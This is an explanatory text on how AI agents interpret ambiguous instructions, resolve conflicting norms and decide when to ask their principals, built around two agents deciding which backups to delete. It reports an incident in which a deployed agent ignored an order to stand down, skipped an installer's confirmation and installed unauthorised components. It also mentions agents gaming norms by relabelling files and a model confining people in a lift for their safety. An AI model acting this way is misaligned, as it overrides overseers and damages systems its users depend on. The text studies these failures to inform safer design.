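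The regret rule limits caution because it counts unnecessary precautions as losses. It rejects plan 3 because that plan moves a backup that both agents are willing to delete. In the dinner-table test, the minimum-regret robot still set the table correctly in 19,997 of 20,000 runs, but with less variety in how it did so.

An agent can also require more confidence before taking a more severe action, as Armesto and Kolb propose. If wrongly deleting backup 2 carries a penalty of c, then deleting it is better than moving it only when the 30-day reading has a probability above 1 − 5/c. This threshold is 0.5 when c is 10, 0.95 when c is 100 and 0.995 when c is 1,000.

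An agent that is unsure what an instruction means can ask the user, and it need not ask often. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that translates instructions into temporal logic one piece at a time. At each step, a language model proposes several answers, and the system keeps enough of them to include the right one with a probability the user sets. It calibrates this choice on instructions with known translations. If several answers remain, a second model narrows them down, and the system asks the user only if that fails. It stops if the right answer isn't among the options. The system had a 99% success rate and a 0.378% user-intervention rate. Adding the second model cut the share of formulas that needed the user's help from 36.5% to 4%.

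Sundarsingh and colleagues' guarantee holds only if new instructions resemble the ones used for calibration and each has a correct translation. It therefore suits a robot that receives many similar commands better than it suits Dana's case of one ambiguous word. Deciding whether a particular question is worth the principal's time requires a separate calculation.

A and B can also start the job before they agree on a reading. Both readings call for deleting backup 1, so A and B can delete it now and free 200 GB. That leaves only backup 2 to settle before Friday.

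## Arguing about which reading of an instruction is right

Once A and B have deleted backup 1, they disagree only about backup 2, which is three months old. They could compare the probabilities they give to each reading, but neither would learn why the other disagrees. They can also argue about what "old" means, as they argued about the tape. Lawyers and judges do this when the two sides in a case read a law differently, and legal theorists have catalogued their arguments.

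### Interpretive canons as defeasible rules

An interpretive canon is a general reason for reading a text in a particular way. In *An argumentation framework for contested cases of statutory interpretation*, Walton, Sartor and Macagno (2016) bring together two partly overlapping earlier lists, one of eleven kinds of argument and one of fourteen. Several of these arguments could apply to Dana's instruction.

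| Canon | Rule | Example from the backups |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meaning | Read a word as a native speaker would | Staff call a backup "old" after about a month |
| Context | Read a word in line with the rules around it | Company policy is to keep backups for one year |
| Purpose | Read a word so that the text serves its purpose | Dana wants 300 GB free by Friday |
| Absurdity | Reject a reading with absurd results | If "old" meant more than a day old, the agents would delete every backup |
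| Redundancy | Reject a reading that makes the words pointless | If the system already deleted expired backups, B's reading would leave nothing for Dana's order to do |

The redundancy argument fails here, because backup 1 had expired a month earlier and was still on the disk. Every canon has exceptions of this kind, so Walton and colleagues treat each one as a defeasible rule. An argument from a canon has three parts:

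- **General rule:** If reading expression E in document D as M satisfies the canon's condition, then E in D should be read as M.
- **Claim about this case:** Reading this expression in this way satisfies the condition.
- **Conclusion:** This expression should be read in this way.

Their main example is a British case in which an employee said that an unfair dismissal had caused humiliation and distress. The law allowed compensation for "loss", and the employer argued that this meant only financial loss. An argument from ordinary meaning supports the employer if people commonly use "loss" that way, which needs separate evidence. An argument from technical meaning could support the employee if lawyers use the word more broadly.

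An opponent can argue for a different reading or show that the canon does not apply, an objection that Walton and colleagues call an undercutter. In another British case, the judge observed that "ordinarily residing with" were common English words and that nothing in the context called for a special sense. This rules out an argument from technical meaning, but another canon, such as purpose, could still support that special sense. An argument from ordinary meaning is harder to rule out because a reader can make it about any expression, while an argument from technical meaning needs a technical context.

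### The argument graph for "old"

A and B start with three arguments:

- **Usage:** Staff call a backup "old" after about a month, so backup 2 is old.
- **Policy:** The company keeps backups for one year, and an instruction about backups should fit that policy, so backup 2 is not old.
- **Purpose:** Dana wants enough free space for the migration, and deleting backup 1 alone doesn't provide it, so backup 2 is old.

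Policy attacks the other two arguments, and both attack it. If the agents have no ranking of canons, the grounded extension is empty, so neither reading wins. A has two arguments and B has one, but this makes no difference because the grounded extension isn't computed by counting the reasons on each side.

An undercutter can break the deadlock. Suppose the agents might find evidence for any of these:

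- **Scope:** The retention policy covers only the tape archive, so it is no guide to backups on this disk. This attacks Policy.
- **Checklist:** Dana copied her sentence from a technicians' checklist, so everyday usage is no guide to it. This attacks Usage.
- **Storage:** The agents could free the space by moving backup 2 to rented storage, so Dana's purpose does not require backup 2 to be old. This attacks Purpose.

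| Arguments added to the first three | Grounded extension | Meaning of "old" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Empty | Undecided |
| Scope | Scope, Usage, Purpose | Over 30 days |
| Checklist | Checklist | Undecided |
| Storage | Storage | Undecided |
| Checklist and Storage | Checklist, Storage, Policy | Past one year |

A needs only one undercutter to win, while B needs two. The agents can check all three undercutters without settling what Dana meant, by looking up which backups the policy covers, comparing her sentence with the checklist, and finding out whether rented storage is available. Arguing about the reading has turned part of a dispute about intent into disputes about facts, which the agents can handle with their earlier methods.

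The argument from purpose also depends on what Dana believed. If she thought backup 1 took up 300 GB, she could have meant "past one year" and still expected to have enough space. So the agents need evidence of what she knew about the disk, as well as the actual sizes.

If none of the undercutters holds, the graph only shows that the canons conflict. In *Interpretation, Argumentation, and the Determinacy of Law*, Sartor (2023) calls a reading defensible if the available arguments possibly support it, and justified if they necessarily support it. When the canons deadlock, both readings of "old" are defensible and neither is justified. Walton, Macagno and Sartor likewise say in *Statutory Interpretation* that analysing the arguments does not always identify a winning reading.

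A ranking of canons would settle the clash. A's reading wins if purpose outranks context, because Purpose then defeats Policy, and B's wins if context outranks both purpose and ordinary meaning. Some legal traditions have such rankings, and Walton and colleagues cite one for criminal law that puts ordinary meaning above technical meaning. A company is unlikely to have one for its staff's messages, so A and B would have to argue about the ranking too. Rotolo, Governatori and Sartor (2015) allow for this in *Deontic Defeasible Reasoning in Legal Interpretation*, where further arguments can decide between conflicting ones. They also distinguish claiming that a reader ought to interpret a text in some way from the weaker claim that a reader may. A and B could agree that they may read "old" either way, but that would be a poor reason to delete a backup that Dana might want.

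Agents should be careful about borrowing a ranking from law. Courts have to let people know in advance what the law requires, so a judge may have good reason to prefer the ordinary meaning of a statute even if the legislature probably intended something else. A and B only want to know what Dana meant, so a canon is useful to them only to the extent that it helps predict that. If she regularly says "old" when she means "expired", they should give that habit more weight than the word's ordinary meaning.

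### Measuring disagreement between interpreters

Written rules for AI systems raise the same problem on a larger scale. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4 operating a lift under Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. A couple wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus, and the model decided to keep them shut in the lift for their own safety.

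He and colleagues measured how much a rule's meaning depends on who interprets it. They took 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023, and tested them on real conversations between people and ChatGPT. Each interpreter judged whether a response complied with a rule. If P(y) is the share of interpreters who gave answer y, their disagreement is the entropy

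D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y).

For yes-or-no answers, D is 0 when everybody agrees and 1 when they split evenly. With five interpreters, a four-to-one split gives a D of 0.72 and a three-to-two split gives 0.97.

Five open models interpreted the 56 rules with no guidance on how to read them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that responses must "clearly recognize" a right to equality and fair treatment, at least one dissented in 94% of them.

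He and colleagues then told all five models to use the same interpretive strategy. They adapted twelve strategies from legal principles and canons and tried each on the five most disputed rules in 5,000 conversations. The table compares the average entropy without a strategy to the lowest and highest averages with one.

| Rule | No strategy | Lowest with a strategy | Highest with a strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
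| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Make few assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Show caution and conservative judgement | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |

The most effective strategy differed from rule to rule, and it reduced disagreement by a quarter to a third. Reading for purpose was among the most effective strategies for the rule about assumptions, but it slightly increased disagreement about human control. Leaving the strategy open isn't neutral, because the models mostly leaned towards broad readings by default. If A and B agreed in advance to read all of Dana's instructions for purpose, this evidence suggests they would still disagree fairly often.

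### Rewriting the rule

Changing the rule's wording had a larger effect. For this experiment, one model played twelve interpreters, each using a different strategy, and a smaller model rewrote the five rules on which they disagreed most. In one version, the smaller model received examples of hard cases and produced ten new wordings per round, and the program kept the one with the least disagreement. In the other, He and colleagues trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning, with a reward for low disagreement and for staying close to the original text. These were the best revisions that most human reviewers thought had kept the original meaning:

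| Original rule | Revised rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, reputation and property | Do not infringe on them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, speech and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
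| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Entropy fell by 72% to 95%. But all twelve interpreters were the same model, so different models might still disagree about the new wording.

The first three revisions turn a duty to do something into a duty to avoid something. A soup recipe neither promotes nor opposes torture, so interpreters could disagree about whether it complied with the original rule. The revision removes that disagreement by allowing only one answer, which may not be the one the rule's authors wanted.

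The prompting method sometimes changed a rule's meaning completely. For example, it turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement that every response include an original song or rhyme teaching positive behaviour. Interpreters can easily agree on whether a response contains a song, but the human reviewers overwhelmingly judged that the rule's meaning had changed. He and colleagues acknowledge that more consistent judgements do not guarantee that a rule matches its author's intent.

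The same is true of Dana's instruction. A could rewrite it as "delete the backups that are more than 30 days old", and B as "delete the backups that are past their retention date". Either version would end the agents' disagreement, but at least one version must be wrong if Dana had a single meaning in mind. The rewrites still give her two precise versions to choose between.

### Testing a specification with hard cases

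Developers can also use disagreement to find weak points in a specification before anyone relies on it. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests that set one value against another. In one, a user asks for a paragraph without caveats telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs.

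Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how far it favoured each of the two values. Zhang and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the twelve models' scores for each value and used the larger one to measure disagreement. At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

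They then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. Three language models judged the results by majority vote.

| Requests tested | At least one model flagged | All five models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The judges flagged all five models on 9.7% of the requests with the most disagreement, compared with 0.7% of those with the least. Some of these cases exposed real contradictions in the specification. For example, when a request could be either dangerous or part of legitimate research, helping may break a safety rule, while refusing may break the rule to "assume best intentions". Disagreement is therefore a good way to decide which parts of a specification to review, but it is weak evidence that any particular rule is faulty, because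 at least one of the five models passed about 90% of the time even in the most disputed group.

The judges also disagreed with each other. Any two of them gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of responses. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change. One judge passed the response because everything in it was true, but another failed it because leaving out established science made it inaccurate. Both were applying the same specification, but they disagreed about whether an omission can break a rule about accuracy.

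Models could also agree without following the specification. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues concluded that this broke the specification, which told models to present any point on a spectrum of opinion and included a similar example about a tobacco company. There may still have been a good reason to refuse.

### When clear instructions conflict

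So far, A and B have used the retention policy only as evidence of what Dana meant. But if the policy requires the company to keep every backup on this disk for a year, deleting backup 2 would violate it whatever "old" means. Even if the agents agreed that "old" means more than 30 days old, they would then have two clear instructions and could not follow both.

Deontic logic, the logic of obligations, permissions and prohibitions, describes such conflicts. In its defeasible versions, a norm applies unless a stronger one defeats it. Governatori and Rotolo (2023), in *Deontic Ambiguities in Legal Reasoning*, consider an act that one norm requires and another forbids, when both have the same rank and nothing clearly shows which prevails. A cautious reasoner accepts neither obligation. However, Governatori and Mullins, in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, point out that the reasoner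 may still need to know whether the act is permitted, because another rule can depend on it. For example, the company might stop checking the integrity of any backup that staff are allowed to delete. A and B would then have to decide whether staff are allowed to delete backup 2, even if they did not intend to delete it themselves.

Ranking the sources of instructions settles many conflicts in advance. In the United States, federal law overrides conflicting state law. Developers similarly train language models to put system-level instructions above users' instructions and retrieved text, although this training does not always work. If the company's policy outranks Dana, A and B must keep backup 2. But a ranking doesn't help when both instructions come from the same person.

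*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) gives rules for handling instructions that change. In its example, Karli keeps changing her mind about who may see her medical information. The system treats anything she hasn't permitted as forbidden and resolves conflicts between her instructions by comparing their scope and timing.

| Conflict | Example | Result |
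|---|---|---|
| A narrower permission comes after a prohibition | "Do not share my medical records", then "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I'm taking" | Her husband may know about the prescriptions, and everything else stays private |
| A broader prohibition comes after a permission | She tells the agent to share her health conditions with her children, then not to share her medical records | The agent shares nothing |
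| A prohibition is narrower than a permission | The agent may share her records but must not tell her husband about her prescriptions | The prohibition is an exception, whichever came first |

The middle row is debatable. Under a common legal canon, a specific provision prevails over a general one, so Karli's children would keep their access. She might have meant to cancel it, or she might have forgotten about it. Olson and colleagues' rule withholds the information in either case, which is the safer mistake if she can easily restore access but can't make anyone forget what they have learned.

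### An agent that ignored an order to stand down

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a real conflict of this kind in a university laboratory that used six AI agents. The main agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had unrestricted command-line access. Its guidelines were to ask first about "anything you're uncertain about", but also to "be resourceful before asking".

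The main agent recommended installing a new software tool immediately. An oversight agent running on a different model, Claude Opus 4.6, objected that nobody had examined the security risks. The head of the laboratory decided to wait. The oversight agent then told the main agent to stand down, and the main agent acknowledged the message.

Six hours after the tool first came up, the head of the laboratory forwarded a social media thread about it for discussion. The main agent presented the tool as the solution to a configuration problem. The head replied "continué", which usually meant "keep talking" in their conversations. The agent answered "with your approval, I will proceed to install" and started at once.

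The installer stopped to ask for confirmation, so the agent ran it again with an option that skipped the question. This installed 107 unauthorised components and overwrote the register of the agent's 17 original skills. The agent then installed software system-wide and tried a command that needed administrator rights, but the system blocked the command. The head of the laboratory noticed and stopped the agent after about twelve minutes. The oversight agent found and removed one package the next day, but only a detailed review days later revealed the rest of the damage.

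Cuadros and Maiga call this a directive weighting error, in which a general instruction to be resourceful outweighed a specific instruction not to install the tool. Under Olson and colleagues' rules, the specific prohibition would have prevailed whichever instruction came first. But those rules also let a later permission override an earlier prohibition of the same scope, so the outcome depends on whether "continué" gave permission. The word followed a proposal to use the tool, which suggests approval, but it was also a habitual filler. Under the grounded standard, if these arguments tie, the agent does not have permission and the order to stand down still applies.

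The thread may have influenced what the agent did, but the agent already favoured the tool and had few technical limits on what it could do. Cuadros and Maiga stress that a single incident can't separate these causes or show how common such errors are. They recommend turning a refusal into a rule that software enforces, and requiring separate authorisation each time an agent seeks more powerful access. For A and B, this would mean locking backup 2 until somebody with authority releases it, so that the backup's safety wouldn't depend on A remembering and correctly weighing a message from B.

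### Separating what is allowed from what is useful

Some systems keep decisions about what is allowed apart from decisions about how to finish the task. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, propose an architecture with three parts:

- A **moral module** uses explicit reasons to work out which types of action are permissible.
- A **decision-making module**, which can be any AI agent, chooses the most effective action within those limits.
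- A **guard** blocks any action that falls outside them.

A moral advisor, such as a person or a committee, corrects the system case by case. In each correction, the advisor names the wrong action, the type of action expected, and the reason. Dana might tell A that it should have moved backup 2 because an auditor will need it. A could then apply that reason to other files the auditor needs, whereas a bare "no" would have taught it only about backup 2.

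In the laboratory, a guard could have blocked the installation whatever the main agent took "continué" to mean. But the guard would first have to recognise that the command counts as installing the tool, and Jahn and colleagues acknowledge that matching specific actions to general types is difficult. They illustrate the design with a hypothetical AI therapist that must balance confidentiality against the risk of self-harm. They leave a full experimental evaluation to later work.

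GRACE needs an agreed source of moral advice, but several people may have a legitimate say in what an agent does. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes the Jiminy architecture, which is designed for such cases. Jiminy takes in the norms and arguments of several stakeholders, such as the user, the manufacturer and the police, and works out which actions the agent may take, even when every option breaks somebody's norm. For backup 2, the stakeholders could be Dana, who needs the space, and the records manager, who is responsible for the retention policy. The records manager might argue that the policy exists so that the company can recover lost data, and that a copy in rented storage would serve that purpose just as well. A and B could then move backup 2 there and free the space for Dana without settling what "old" means.

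Alcaraz notes that Jiminy often performs poorly in large, uncertain environments where the consequences of an action are unclear. The thesis therefore combines this kind of argument with reinforcement learning, so that an agent can learn from experience which actions break the stakeholders' norms. It also identifies a new risk called norm avoidance, in which an agent learns to game the norms. Defeasible rules may be especially vulnerable because they have exceptions. For example, if the retention policy did not cover temporary files, an agent could relabel backup 2 as a temporary file and delete it.

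## Deciding whether to ask the principal

A and B have argued about what "old" means and still disagree about backup 2. Deleting it carries a loss of 100 if Dana wanted to keep it, and moving it to rented storage carries a loss of 5 whatever she meant. They could also ask her a clarifying question, one whose answer would rule out at least one reading, but that would take up her time in the week of the migration.

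### When a question is worth its cost

An agent should ask when the expected improvement in its plan is greater than the cost of asking. That improvement is the value of the question:

value = (lowest expected loss without asking) − (expected loss when the agent chooses a plan after hearing the answer).

Suppose asking Dana adds a loss of c, and her answer shows which reading she meant. If she meant "more than 30 days old", the agents delete backup 2 and lose nothing more. If she meant "past one year", they move it and lose another 5. A gives the one-year reading a probability of 0.02, and B gives it 0.7.

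| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without asking | 2 (delete) | 5 (move) |
| Expected loss with asking | c + 0.1 | c + 3.5 |
| Value of the question | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Both agents want to ask if c is below 1.5. Between 1.5 and 1.9 only A does, and above 1.9 neither does.

A gains more from asking than B does, even though A is 98% sure of its reading and B is only 70% sure. Asking protects A from a small chance of a large loss, because A intends to delete the backup. B intends only to move it, so the most that asking can save B is an unnecessary move.

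If p is the probability of the 30-day reading, the value of asking is the smaller of 95(1 − p) and 5p. It peaks at 4.75 when p is 0.95, where deleting and moving look equally good. It is only 2.5 when p is 0.5, where an agent is least sure what Dana meant. A rule such as "ask when you are less than 90% sure" would make B ask and let A delete the backup without asking. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) criticises fixed thresholds because they need tuning for each task. Its agents instead weigh the expected gain from a question against the effort it demands of the user.

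The value of asking also depends on what the team would do if nobody asked. If the team would move backup 2, A expects to lose 5 instead of 2, and asking is worth 4.9 to A. If the team would delete it, B expects to lose 70, and asking is worth 66.5 to B. An unresolved disagreement therefore makes asking more attractive to whichever agent would have to give way.

### Choosing the question

Suppose the agents think Dana meant one of four age limits, all equally likely: 30 days, 60 days, six months or one year. Backup 2 is three months old, so they should delete it under the two shorter limits and move it under the two longer ones. Suppose also that the 60-day and one-year limits come from written rules and the other two from habit. The table measures information in bits, where one bit halves a list of equally likely readings.

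| Question to Dana | Information | Expected loss after the answer | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the limit come from a written rule? | 1 bit | 5 | 0 |
| Is the limit 30 days? | 0.81 bits | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| Is a three-month-old backup old? | 1 bit | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| What is the limit? | 2 bits | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A good question separates readings that call for different plans. Asking Dana about written rules would halve the list of possible readings, but it wouldn't help here, because either answer would leave one reading that favours deletion and one that doesn't. Asking for the exact limit wouldn't improve this plan any further, though it would help the next time she wants old backups deleted. Asking "Should we delete backup 2?" would get a useful answer even if her reading was not on the list.

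An agent without probabilities can use the worst case instead. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, define the value of a missing fact as the loss that the safest plan could still incur without it:

Δ = min over plans x of max{loss of x if the fact holds, loss of x if it does not}.

Each loss here is a regret, as in the maximum-regret rule. Δ for the fact that Dana wants to keep backup 2 is 5, the largest regret from moving that backup.

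In one task, an agent schedules rides for two vehicles. The best schedule changes if vehicle 1 has to return by 10:00, but not if vehicle 2 has to return by 10:40, although the two facts sound equally important. The value of a fact can also depend on what the agent already knows. A 25-minute limit on each ride makes no difference by itself, but it does once the agent knows the other missing facts. An agent should therefore reconsider its remaining questions after each answer.

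### Disagreement as a signal

When A and B choose different plans, at least one of them has probably misjudged what Dana wants. They can check for this without bothering her by comparing their plans. But comparing plans won't reveal a misreading they share, so the more alike the agents are, the fewer mistakes they will find this way.

Disagreement can also lead agents to ask unnecessary questions. One agent might think the limit is 30 days and another might think it is 60, but both would delete backup 2. The agents should therefore compare what they would do under each reading before asking Dana to choose one.

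Some systems get several opinions by running one model many times. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes a comparison method in which these samples vote on whether to ask or answer. Voting doesn't account for how much is at stake. If one sample in ten indicates that Dana wants to keep backup 2, the majority will favour deleting it. But deleting it carries a 10% chance of losing 100, which is an expected loss of 10, compared with a loss of only 5 from moving it.

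### What current agents do

Agents often act on an ambiguous instruction without checking it. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 30 ambiguous computer tasks. On average, the models showed a tendency to act on unfounded assumptions in 74% of the tasks. In one task, a user asked an agent to run a script that tidied a folder. The folder held two scripts, and agents often chose one by its name and ran it without reading it, which deleted all the files.

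*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem with a benchmark called UnderspecBench. It has 69 families of software operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches or expired files. Each family has 32 versions of the instruction, for a total of 2,208 across the benchmark. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify its target, and how much damage a mistake could do. A program checks what the agent changed.

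Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of a model and a harness, the software that lets a model use tools. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where agents acted, they crossed a boundary by changing the wrong object or doing more than the task required. The main cause was an unclear target. When the instruction named the exact object, 67.9% of the runs where agents acted were safe and successful, compared with 8.6% when the target was vaguest. One of the vague phrases was "the old one", which is close to what Dana wrote. An unclear action had a smaller effect, reducing the share of safe and successful runs from 50.9% to 29.4%.

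Cues that a mistake could cause wide damage barely reduced how often agents acted, from 65.5% of runs to 64.0%. An agent that weighed its options would have held back more often, because acting requires more confidence when a mistake would do more harm.

How often the agents asked varied widely. DeepSeek-v4 asked a question in 1.7% of runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 44.5%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in its own harness but only 10.5% in another, so a designer can change how often an agent asks without changing the model. Agents asked more often as the target became less clear. Ji and colleagues suggest that this is because an agent can list the possible targets and ask which one the user meant, but has nothing definite to ask about when the user's intention is vague.

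Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) built *ClarifyCodeBench* to test whether models ask about details missing from programming problems. They removed one to three necessary details from each of 419 problems and let six models either ask a question or write the code. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards asking about the missing details early, the best model scored 0.30. When two details were missing, no model asked about both in more than 8% of those problems. Extra reasoning didn't help Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 0.12 with or without it.

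Models did much better in *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026), which has 2,250 vague versions of 750 problems. Over a dialogue, the best of eleven agents recovered 95% of the missing technical requirements and took an average of 1.49 turns to clarify each one, compared with 2.40 for the slowest agent. One likely reason for the better results is that ClarEval pushes agents to ask questions, whereas ClarifyCodeBench lets them start coding without asking. If so, models are better at wording a useful question than at recognising when they need to ask one.

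Most of these models are small or old by late-2026 standards. Tang and colleagues tested newer ones, including GPT-6.1 Sol, on 43 planning tasks in which a simulated user knew facts missing from the records. In the next table, a loss of 0 means the plan was the best possible, and a loss of 1 usually means nobody could carry it out.

| Model | Questions per task | First plans that were impossible | Average loss of first plan | Average loss when given every fact |
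|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

GPT-6.1 Sol could solve nearly all the tasks when it had the facts, but when it had to ask for them, it asked many questions and often the wrong ones. On the main group of larger tasks, it asked an average of 11.2 questions and learned only 37% of the facts that mattered. Across all the tasks, the three models that asked regularly learned 39% to 52% of the facts that would change the plan, and 32% to 41% of similar facts that would not. So the newest models may ask more questions than their predecessors, but they are still poor at working out which answers would change what they do.

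### Should agents guess less or infer more?

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) seems to fault agents for the opposite reason. Its benchmark, TiGanEval, has 64 software and research tasks. In one, a user whose online checkout keeps timing out asks for a feature that retries the payment. The first payment has usually gone through, so a simple retry would charge the customer twice. The user doesn't know this, but an agent could find out by reading the logs.

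Each task has five requirements, and the instruction covers at most two of them. An agent can discover the rest from the project's code and records or by running experiments. The success rates of eight frontier models fell by 53 to 67 percentage points when they received this partial instruction instead of the full one. GPT-5.6-Sol, for example, fell from 64.1% to 10.9%. Liu and colleagues also examined 100 real sessions between users and coding agents. In 56 of them, the first instruction left out something necessary, and an agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added later.

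Ji and colleagues fault agents for guessing, while Liu and colleagues fault them for inferring too little. The results are compatible because the missing information is in different places. In UnderspecBench, several objects may fit the description, and only the user can say which one they meant. In TiGanEval, the evidence is in the project, and the user can't supply it.

Many of the failures in TiGanEval also came from guessing. In 25 of the 100 failed runs that Liu and colleagues examined, the agent made up its own rule instead of following one the project documented. In another 21, the agent ran a test that showed the problem but never fixed it. In both benchmarks, agents acted on assumptions they could have checked with the user or in the records.

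Each benchmark mostly contains one kind of gap, but an agent at work has to find out which kind it faces. It can search the records before asking the principal. If a search takes effort s and settles the matter with probability k, and asking takes effort c, then searching first takes s + (1 − k)c on average. This is less than the effort of asking straight away when s is less than kc. If k were 52% for A and B, as in the real sessions, they should search first whenever a search takes less than about half the effort of asking Dana.

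Whether an agent should infer, test or ask also depends on whether it can undo a mistake.

| What is unclear | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Something the records settle | Does the retention policy cover this disk? | Look it up |
| Something a harmless trial settles | Does deleting a file free its space at once? | Delete a test file |
| The principal's wishes, for a step that is easy to undo | Which folder should hold the migration log? | Choose one and tell Dana |
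| The principal's wishes, for a step that nobody can cheaply undo | Should backup 2 go? | Ask first if the question is worth its cost, and otherwise take the safer option |

A can still use inference to help make the last kind of decision, since Dana's past messages may show how she uses "old". But if searching them only makes A more confident, and asking her would still be worthwhile, A shouldn't delete the backup without asking.

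### When to ask

A question loses its value once the agent has acted on the wrong assumption. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as a limit:

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of the actions so far that depend on the missing information).

They tested the effect of timing by removing information from tasks and supplying it after an agent had completed a set share of its usual number of steps. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

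| When the information arrived | Goal, short tool-use tasks | Input data, short tool-use tasks | Goal, code repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 10% of the steps | 78% | 46% | 86% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% |

On the short tasks, learning the goal late was no better than never learning it. Learning which data to use still helped somewhat until about halfway through. In code repair, however, learning the goal still helped near the end, and on a third set of tasks the timing had no clear effect. Each figure is based on at most a few dozen combinations of task and model. The results support asking about goals early, but not a fixed deadline of 10%.

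On their own, the models asked late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Only one of A and B's steps depends on Dana's answer. They can prepare the rest of the migration without making her answer less useful. It becomes useless only once they delete or move backup 2. They still have to give her time to reply. If they ask on Tuesday and have heard nothing by Thursday, they can move the backup.

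### Principals who do not know the answer

The calculation so far assumes that Dana can answer. If she can answer only with probability k, the question is worth 1.9k to A and 1.5k to B, but it takes just as much of her time. When k is 0.5, asking is worthwhile for both agents only if c is below 0.75.

Dana may also answer confidently and be wrong. In one TiGanEval task, the user proposes splitting database text at every comma, although some quoted values contain commas. In 10 of the 100 failed runs that Liu and colleagues examined, the agent acted on a user's mistaken belief even though the records contradicted it. Dana has the final say on what she wants, but she can be wrong about whether a tape is readable or an auditor needs a file.

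The agents can make the question easier for the principal to answer by including the facts she needs. If they ask "What do you mean by old?", she has to remember what is on the disk. If they ask "Backup 2 is three months old. Should we delete it, or pay to move it?", she can decide even if she had never thought about what counts as old. If the answer depends on the retention policy, the agents should ask the records manager instead.

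### Approval fatigue

People who receive many requests for approval can start to accept them without much thought, which is called approval fatigue. Besides taking time to answer, a question may therefore make later answers less reliable.

Suppose Dana always approves a deletion she wants, but also approves a share f of the deletions she doesn't want, out of habit. The value of asking her about backup 2 falls to 1.9(1 − f) for A. B should delete the backup after a "yes" only if f is below about 2.3%. Above that, B should move the backup whatever she says, so B gains nothing by asking.

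Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may be reasonable, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) gives more direct evidence. Software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. A system that learns from past approvals could therefore treat an approval as a sign of trust when the user was just tired or rushed.

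Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without approval, and in 31, the approval request didn't explain what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script can look routine whatever code the script contains. Because the study started from reports of trouble, it can't show how often automatic approval does no harm.

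Asking for approval too often can weaken oversight. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical systems, one that asks for approval five times and another that asks hundreds of times. The second system's reviewer is more likely to miss a malicious action because it comes after so many harmless ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Anthropic and Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and that attackers may try to cause it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that adding agents makes the problem worse because there are more actions to review.

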